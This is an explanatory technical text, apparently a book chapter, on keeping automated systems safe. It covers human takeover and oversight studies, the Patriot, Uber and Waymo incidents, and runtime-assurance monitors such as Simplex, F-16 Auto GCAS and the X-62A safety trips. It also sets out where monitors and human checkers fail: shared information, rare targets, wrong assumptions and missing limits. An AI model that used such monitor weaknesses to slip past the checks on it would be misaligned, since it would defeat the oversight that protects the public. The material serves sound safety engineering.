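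The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. Suppose half of drivers take over within 2.5 seconds and one in 20 needs more than 5. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, the average is 2.7 seconds, but one takeover in 2,000 takes more than 10. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds. If 100,000 cars each hand control to the driver once a day, about 50 drivers a day will take longer than that. United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping, normally gives drivers at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

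Drivers can take much longer than that when there is no emergency. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after the car prompted them.

A quick takeover may also be a poor one. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. Most studies stop timing well before then. Weaver and DeLucia pooled 51 experiments in 2022 and found that drivers who had been busy with another task took over more slowly and less well.

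All of this assumes that the car can detect when it needs help. In test-track experiments that Victor and colleagues published in 2018, it didn't. Volunteers supervised an automated car that followed another car faultlessly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automated car drove straight on. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and the researchers had explicitly told some of them what the car couldn't do.

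In 2021 Pipkorn and colleagues analysed these 76 drivers' responses in more detail. All the drivers who crashed had reported high trust that the car would avoid the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. This correlation doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes, but the results weaken any safety argument that treats "eyes on the road, hands on the wheel" as proof of supervision.

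These volunteers also knew they were in an experiment, and most met their first emergency within an hour, whereas ordinary owners may wait months. In 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned when its attention reminders would come, responded soon enough to stop them escalating, and then went back to what they had been doing. A test on the first day would have measured different behaviour from a test on the thirtieth.

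### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's operators believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

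The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, summarised in a 2004 publication, found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles in general and were far too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't check the wider air picture. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise its false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

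On 2 April another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force described the Patriot as a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust its software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but this war had few missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. With some 60 Patriot batteries in the field, there were potentially millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

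Giving the Patriot's operators more control would not have helped the Tornado's crew much on its own, because the operators also needed different information. They were already supposed to check the software's output, but they had one minute to do it and no source other than a symbol the same software had produced.

### The test driver in Tempe

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a safety operator behind the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the drive and looked up about a second before the impact.

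The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The company had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

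Uber's design left hard emergency braking to the operator when she was least likely to be ready, and the software's only alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Judging by the takeover experiments, even an attentive driver who relied on that alert could not have responded in time.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The case involved both a software fault and a human error, and fixing one could not fix the other.

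NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the software fault. The cars have features that keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

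On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and past children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the corrected software. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

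The incidents continued, and by late November the Austin school district had documented 19 and had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the district in December to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns.

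At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The Waymo stopped first, and three other cars came from behind it and passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

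The November correction could not have prevented this. It kept the software from prioritizing courtesy to the bus over the requirement to remain stopped, and on 12 January the car did stop. The software would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped for the bus.

In letters to Senator Edward Markey describing their remote staff, Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies all said that their vehicles keep control and can reject dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The claim is probably true for some kinds of advice. If a remote agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. But if the car requests help because it cannot reliably determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

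The senator's staff also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's overseas agents work in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, and the car was standing still. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. Its account is preliminary, and it expected the full investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

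### Waymo's defence and the second investigation

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymos.

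The comparison with human drivers looks doubtful for Austin, though. Waymo's cars had about two dozen recorded violations there in the first half of the school year. Peña put the human total at more than 10,000 a year before the district began to reduce it. On those figures, Waymo's cars would match people only if they were at least one in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus, and their real share was probably smaller. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse than people. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. By the 3/λ rule, two dozen passes without a collision show only that fewer than about one pass in eight ends in one.

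Koopman also pointed out that either the fault was old and Waymo had failed to notice it or act on it, or it was new and the cars' earlier mileage was weak evidence of how the new software would behave near buses. The recall report supports the view that the fault was new. However, Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that release can't have caused them.

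In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction. The agency will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

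That gap probably reflects a real drop in violations. Austin recorded at least four in the two months after the correction. If they had continued at two a month, the chance of none in the roughly five school months between March and November would be about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. This assumes that the bus cameras and the police worked as before. The gap also suggests that the November 2025 correction was not enough by itself, and that something Waymo did later stopped the violations.

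### Why joint error rates mislead

Suppose a machine makes a mistake in one case in 1,000, and the person checking it makes a mistake in one case in 100. A safety argument that multiplies the two promises one joint error in 100,000. As with redundant programs, that is correct only if the two fail independently. The general formula is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the machine is wrong).

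If the person errs in a fifth of the cases that the machine gets wrong, the result is 1/1,000 × 1/5, or one in 5,000. This is how 100,000 cases would divide:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 98,920 | 980 | 99,900 |
| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The person still errs once in 100 cases and the machine once in 1,000, so testing them separately would give the same results as before. But they now both err in 20 of the same cases, when only one would be expected if their errors were independent. Those 20 cases make up only 2 per cent of the person's mistakes, so a manager who reviews a random sample of those mistakes could easily miss the pattern.

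People and machines can fail together for several reasons. An odd arrangement of lights may confuse both. People may also rely on the machine for their information. A remote agent sees the street through the car's cameras, and the Patriot crew saw the aircraft as a symbol on the Patriot's display. Difficulty may be another reason. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so the questions left for people are probably harder than average.

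People also check less accurately when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to searching luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. If 99 of every 100 buses that a car cannot interpret have their signals off, an agent who always answers "No" will be right 99 per cent of the time but will miss every bus with its signals on.

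The formula also leaves out mistakes that the person adds. Suppose the car asks for help in 1,000 of the 100,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 it would otherwise get wrong, and always follows the answer. The agent gets a fifth of those 90 wrong, or 18. She also gets 2 per cent of the other 910 wrong, adding about 18 errors in cases the car would have handled correctly by itself. Including the 10 errors in cases where the car didn't ask for help, the total is 46. This is a useful reduction from 100, but still far more than the one error claimed in the safety argument.

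### Measuring the team

Tests need to measure how often the person errs when the machine is wrong. Waiting for machine errors to occur naturally is slow. If the person's error rate in these cases is near one in five, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 machine errors, and a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases takes about 250,000 cases to produce them.

Testers can deliberately give people cases with known answers. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A robotaxi company could add recorded scenes that its software has misjudged, and whose correct answers are known, to its agents' ordinary queue. By the 3/λ rule, 300 such scenes without a wrong answer would support a claim that agents get fewer than 1 per cent of them wrong.

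But Wolfe's result implies that if a tenth of the questions are tests, dangerous cases are no longer rare, and the agents will do better than they normally would. Keeping the tests down to one question in 100 means spreading 300 scenes over 30,000 questions. A large fleet can probably produce that many, but a trial of a few prototypes can't. The scenes also have to resemble future errors, and a software update can change which questions reach the agents, so the company has to repeat the measurement after major updates.

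Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, samples their answers for quality checks, and suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake until the agent is retrained. These are sensible ways to manage staff, but an average correctness score can hide the errors in the second row of the table, and pressure to answer quickly may well cause more of them.

Testers should compare the team with the machine alone and the person alone, because a team can do worse than its better member. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person. Most of these experiments involved tasks at a screen,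 which makes them closer to remote assistance than to driving.

Endsley developed a method for measuring situation awareness in which testers pause a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. To assess trust, testers can record how often people accept the machine's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. If the two rates are nearly equal, people are not telling good advice from bad, even if they feel confident.

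Tests also need realistic conditions. An agent who answers one question correctly in a quiet room may do worse at 5 a.m., or when requests pile up, as they did during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's night shift runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts.

### Rules on remote assistance

In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. In *remote driving*, the person steers or brakes. The distinction matters legally and technically, but not all companies limit themselves to remote assistance. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

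No federal standard governed remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings in spring 2026. Companies set their own limits on delay, and they reported average one-way delays ranging from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Earlier research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. When a remote worker is advising a parked car about a bus, the quality of the advice surely matters more than the delay.

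All seven companies declined to reveal how often their staff help the cars. Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but it considers how often the cars request help a trade secret. The company says this figure matters little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. Competitors might learn something from the figure, but a regulator could receive it in confidence.

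Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation, School Bus Fleet reports. In July 2026 NHTSA began its first revision of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, and it is collecting comments on subjects including remote assistance (Holland & Knight, 2026). The agency also regulates some companies individually. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no conventional controls, needs federal exemptions to operate. The company told Markey in a letter that its first exemption expressly permits remote guidance and attaches training and reporting requirements.

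In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary industry standard for remote assistance. Under the standard, remote staff may give information or advice, but the vehicle does the driving. It also includes guidance on training. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against the standard. The auditors spent several days at a remote-assistance site, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed the standard. According to Waymo, the audit covered procedures. The company reports no measurement of how often an agent and a car are both wrong at the same time.

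California goes further than the federal government and sets training requirements for the remote staff of driverless vehicles. A 2024 state law also requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line open, let emergency workers at the scene speak to a remote operator through the vehicle, and direct their cars out of an area when officials order it. Under rules adopted in April 2026, the state can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed, or operation in certain weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

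Since 2021, German law has required every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a human. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and to approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it can't continue by itself. The law makes clear who must decide whether to approve a manoeuvre, but a qualified supervisor can still make the wrong decision.

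## Can a monitor keep a system safe when it could not be fully tested?

Under German law, a person approves a driverless vehicle's doubtful manoeuvres. Engineers can give part of that job to a second program, much simpler than the one that drives. In *runtime assurance*, this trusted monitor watches an unproven controller during operation and switches to a simple fallback when a limit is near. A household circuit breaker similarly cuts the power when the current gets too high, even if the appliance drawing it was invented after the breaker was installed.

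In 2015, the Department of Defense had high hopes for monitors because it no longer expected human operators to be a sufficient safeguard. It wanted designs that provably confine a machine to behaviour it can recover from. Analysis and testing would then shift from the complex software to a simpler mechanism.

### The parts

Suppose the delivery firm builds a larger robot that drives on roads at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). A neural network that nobody can test fully does the driving. The department's definitions divide the design into four parts:

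| Part | What it is | On the road-going robot |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | Software that lacks the certification its role requires, perhaps because it learns | The neural network |
| Monitor and switch | A certified program that compares behaviour with known limits and changes over while there is still time to recover | A program that compares the gap ahead with the stopping distance |
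| Transition component | Certified software that takes the machine from wherever the failure left it to a state the baseline can handle | A routine that straightens the wheels and brakes |
| Baseline component | Certified software that keeps critical functions going in limited conditions, using predictable rules | A program that creeps to the nearest parking bay |

The transition component is easy to forget, but it is needed when the baseline cannot take over immediately. For example, a baseline that can only drive at walking pace cannot control a robot taking a bend at 54 km/h.

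### Simplex

The design comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for a different purpose. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) aimed to let factories and armed forces upgrade software without stopping the machinery. The usual safeguard was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. That protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. It also makes upgrading pointless or risky, because a new version is outvoted if it runs on a minority of the computers, and its bugs can determine the output if it runs on a majority.

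Simplex keeps an old, reliable program ready to take over from the new one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. One is fast but could not be verified, and the other is slow but has been proved correct. The fast program goes first, and a small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the items.

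The output is therefore always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Checking that a list of a million items is in order also takes only about a million comparisons, while a simple method such as bubble sort may need 500 billion to sort it.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. But a monitor can check whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. If so, Sha's approach allows the command without proof that it is correct. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, and its secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

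The monitor and fallback must also keep working when the untrusted software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and its guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run in every control cycle. If the neural network's program crashes the operating system they all share, the robot loses its protection. Sha and his collaborators proposed putting the monitor and fallback on a separate programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect them.

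### When to switch

The robot's brakes take half a second to respond and then reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. At speed *v* it covers 0.5*v* metres before the brakes act and *v*²/(2 × 5) metres while braking. At 15 m/s, that makes

7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The monitor therefore has to act before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 30 metres. If it checks ten times a second, it has to act slightly earlier. Suppose the gap is 31 metres at one check, and the monitor leaves the network in control. If the network accelerates at 2 m/s², then by the next check the robot is moving at 15.2 m/s and needs 30.7 metres to stop, but has only 29.5. To prevent this, the monitor must switch at about 32.2 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general version of this margin, which depends on how fast the machine's state can change and the time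 between checks.

The 30-metre rule applies to only one speed. At 10 m/s the robot needs 15 metres to stop, and at 20 m/s it needs 50. These points lie on a curve that marks the smallest gap the robot needs at each speed. Combinations of speed and gap from which it can stop in time are called *recoverable states*. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes them from the larger set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A robot moving at 15 m/s, 10 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything, but the monitor can no longer stop it in time.

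Once a robot in a recoverable state starts to brake, every metre it travels reduces both the gap and its remaining stopping distance by a metre, so it stays recoverable until it stops. In general, engineers look for a set of states that contains no accidents and that the machine never leaves if the fallback takes over anywhere inside it. If the monitor allows only commands that keep the machine in this set, a safe recovery is always available.

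Finding the set is much harder for an aircraft, whose position and motion take twelve numbers to describe even if no part of it bends. A common shortcut is to use an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that fits inside the true set, because the monitor can use one short formula to check whether the machine is inside it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fixed ellipsoids are conservative for nonlinear systems. For instance, if the true set were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions but only about one part in 3,000 in twelve, so the monitor would keep taking over when it didn't need to.

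The alternative is to calculate more during operation. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a program calculates everywhere a vehicle could reach in a short time. The monitor switches if that region touches an obstacle or overlaps the region another vehicle could reach. This method accounts for the actual situation, but the computer has to finish the calculation before the answer is out of date.

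Designers also need a rule for switching back. If the robot returned control to the network as soon as the gap exceeded 32.2 metres, the network might accelerate and trigger the monitor repeatedly. Requiring a larger gap before switching back, say 45 metres, prevents most of these repeated switches. Another option is a filter that adjusts the network's commands gradually as the gap nears the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this approach with the abrupt switch in Simplex.

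### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this approach on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths.

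The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. According to DefenceTalk, it starts the recovery when impact is imminent. In one rescue that Fighter Sweep describes, the recovery of a student pilot's jet began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The jet went from loss of control to full recovery in just under 30 seconds, and pilots who pass out can be incapacitated for much longer.

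A rough calculation shows how the stopping rule carries over. Suppose a jet at that speed, 335 m/s, is diving at 45 degrees and takes 2 seconds to roll upright. It drops about 470 metres while it rolls. It then pulls up at 5 g, of which about 4 g, or 39 m/s², bends its path upwards. The further loss of height is

335² × (1 − cos 45°)/39 ≈ 840 metres,

so the recovery has to begin at least 1,300 metres above the ground.

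Pulling up much earlier would be safer in this dive but would cause false alarms. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose, and a jet that pulled up in the middle of an attack could get its pilot killed. The developers therefore ranked avoiding collisions below two other requirements, doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This leaves less margin for errors in the map or the jet's position. The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog reports, and can take back control once the jet is clear, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*.

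Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/λ rule, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 pull-ups. In service, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

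This is good evidence, because an unconscious pilot could hardly have recovered without help. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The F-16 is also an easy case for a monitor, because its pilots very rarely need one. The system made a dozen rescues in twelve years, on a fleet that already had more than 600 equipped jets by 2016. A learned controller, by contrast, might approach its limits on every flight.

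### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Machine-learning software began flying it in late 2022. According to The Air Current, the jet has "safety trips" that date from the 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet nears a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that things still look bad at first after a trip, then slowly improve. He rates each of these flights as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

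The engineers left the trips unchanged while they rewrote almost everything else. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Conventional certification could not have kept up with that pace. The software later flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

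Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the safety pilots never had to take control in the 21 missions before the dogfights. That record alone is weak evidence about the software, since a controller that needed a pilot to take over on one flight in ten would still have an 11 per cent chance of matching it. The magazine also reports that the software consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulator had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before live flying. A monitor has the same weakness, because it enforces only the limits its designers thought to include.

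The tests have since become more realistic. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that new software used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Earlier tests typically relied on simulated sensor data, which are much cleaner. In April 2026 the school also tested safety rules that keep autonomous software within limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

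New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that all of these flights carried a safety pilot. The pilot served as what the department calls the baseline component, although the department's definition calls for certified software. The X-62A is therefore strong evidence that the monitor and the transition work, but not that a machine can recover without a pilot.

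### Combat aircraft with no safety pilot

General Atomics began flying the YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in August 2025. In February 2026 it flew for over four hours with mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace, connected to the aircraft's flight control system, as Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Keeping mission software separate from flight control suits runtime assurance, since the mission software can set the route while more trusted software keeps the aircraft flying.

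On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot, which miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) also attributes the fault to the autopilot, which it describes as newly designed and high-performance. The company changed the software and resumed flights in May.

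It is not clear from the public accounts whether a separate monitor was running. Whether or not one was, the crash is a warning about the layer that everything else relies on. The Boeing 777's designers chose a fallback that had been in service for decades, but a new type of aircraft may have no comparable fallback.

A monitor that works exactly as designed can also fail to prevent a collision if it relies on a wrong weight. If the road-going robot carries too much and brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 35.6 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the monitor assumes 5 m/s² and switches at 30 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at 24 km/h.

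The other new aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in a multi-day exercise watched by the Air Force's operational testers, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In October, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and its software worked out the manoeuvres, as ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* (2026) reports. These flights show that the aircraft can follow instructions, but to judge its safeguards we would need to know how often they activated and whether they worked. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032.

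### How much testing a monitor can save

Suppose the delivery firm wants to show that its road-going robot has an accident less than once in a million hours. By the 3/λ rule, that takes three million hours of driving without an accident. With a monitor, the firm can split the claim in two. If the monitor has to intervene less than once in 1,000 hours, and fewer than one in 1,000 interventions fails, the accident rate is below one in a million hours. Showing the first part takes about 3,000 hours of driving in which the monitor never has to intervene. Showing the second takes about 3,000 successful interventions, which testers can trigger on purpose, as they did with the F-16's pull-ups.

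This is the best argument for runtime assurance, but it depends on the test rescues resembling the real ones. If the network mostly fails on icy roads and the testers triggered every rescue on dry roads, perhaps a fifth of real rescues will fail. That would mean one accident per 5,000 hours, 200 times the target rate. A proof about the monitor could cover every case in its model, but it would apply to icy roads only if the model included them.

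### What the monitor can sense

The 30-metre rule works only if the monitor has information about the obstacle. If that information comes from the same neural network that drives the robot, the monitor will miss any pedestrian the robot misses.

A monitor can work with much simpler information than the system it checks. The Uber car in Arizona kept reclassifying the pedestrian, but a monitor only has to detect that something solid is in the way, so it can use its own sensor and a simpler program. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes this approach in extending the Simplex architecture to perception, and lets the learned software and the safety software cooperate. It argues that different algorithms or sensors share fewer failures than copies of the same one. They can still share some, since low sun or heavy spray may affect several sensors at once.

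A monitor can also be dangerous when it reacts to a hazard that doesn't exist. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Comparing several sensors reduces this risk, and so does letting a pilot override the system, provided there is a pilot who understands what is happening.

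### Limits that are hard to write down

Auto GCAS has an unusually clear limit, which is that the aircraft's predicted path must not meet the ground. Limits on speed and structural load are similarly clear. But to enforce a rule against passing a school bus with its lights flashing, a monitor has to recognise the lights, which is the same difficult problem the driving system already faces.

Sha proposes separating critical properties from desirable ones and protecting only the critical ones. For a sorting program, correctness is critical and speed is desirable. This approach works well for aircraft, where a few measurable limits prevent most disasters, but less well for a robotaxi, because stopping for a school bus is critical and no simple measurement captures it.

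Even a collision limit needs assumptions about other people. Two of the robots driving towards each other at 15 m/s need 60 metres between them, provided both brake. If an oncoming human driver never brakes, no gap is enough, because she will hit the robot after it has stopped. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes such assumptions explicit by combining Simplex with assume-guarantee reasoning, so that each component's switching rule follows from the assumptions about its surroundings. This helps engineers find a missing assumption, but it doesn't ensure that other drivers will behave as assumed.

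### A fallback that is safe

The road-going robot can brake to a stop, although this isn't always safe, as the blocked streets of San Francisco showed. An aircraft has to keep flying. Designers disagree about how much to prove about the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that verifies the fallback and the monitor very thoroughly, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback and checks its plans during operation.

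*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. On the robot, it would work roughly as follows. Before the robot carries out the network's next command, the fallback proposes a complete plan for what to do afterwards, such as braking to a stop. A checker works out where the command and the plan would lead. If they end safely, the robot carries out the command and stores the plan. If they don't, or if the check takes too long, the robot follows the plan it stored one step earlier. As long as the robot starts with a plan that has passed the check, it will always have one.

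The fallback can therefore be a neural network itself. In one of the team's case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checker still needs an accurate model of the machine and enough time to use it.

The monitor also needs a definition of a safe final state. If it checks only for collisions, it will accept a robot that has stopped across a fire station's exit. Although engineers can mark exits and level crossings on a map as no-stopping areas, this doesn't work for a street that one robot can safely block but fifty can't. A monitor for a fleet therefore needs data on where the other robots are about to stop.

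## How is the evidence turned into a decision to use the system?

Suppose the delivery firm has a proof of its crossing rule, timed trials, simulations and a monitor with a good record. It can't add these results up, because they measure different things under different conditions. Somebody has to consider them together and decide whether the robot may go into service. For an American weapon, that person is the *milestone decision authority*, the official who approves a programme's move from one stage to the next. For a car, it may be a regulator or just the maker.

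Engineers increasingly present the evidence as an assurance case. They break one broad claim about the system into narrower ones, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

### A worked assurance case

The pavement robot's makers want to claim that it can cross roads in one town, in daylight, without a steadily moving car hitting it. Such a car can hit the robot only if it arrives while the robot is on the road, so there can be no collision if the robot needs 6 seconds to cross and no car will arrive for 8.

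| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the kerb only if no car will arrive within 8 seconds | A proof about the software, and track trials of the camera | The camera measures distance as well on the street as on the track |
| It reaches the far kerb in 6 seconds | 500 timed crossings | Every robot moves at 1.5 metres per second |
| It crosses only roads up to 9 metres wide | A survey of the town's roads | The map stays up to date |

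The logic is sound, but a careful reader would check what the robots carried in the 500 timed crossings and find that it was small parcels. With a full load on a cold morning, a robot travels at only 1.1 metres per second and takes 8.2 seconds to cross, so a car that was 8 seconds away can reach it just before the far kerb.

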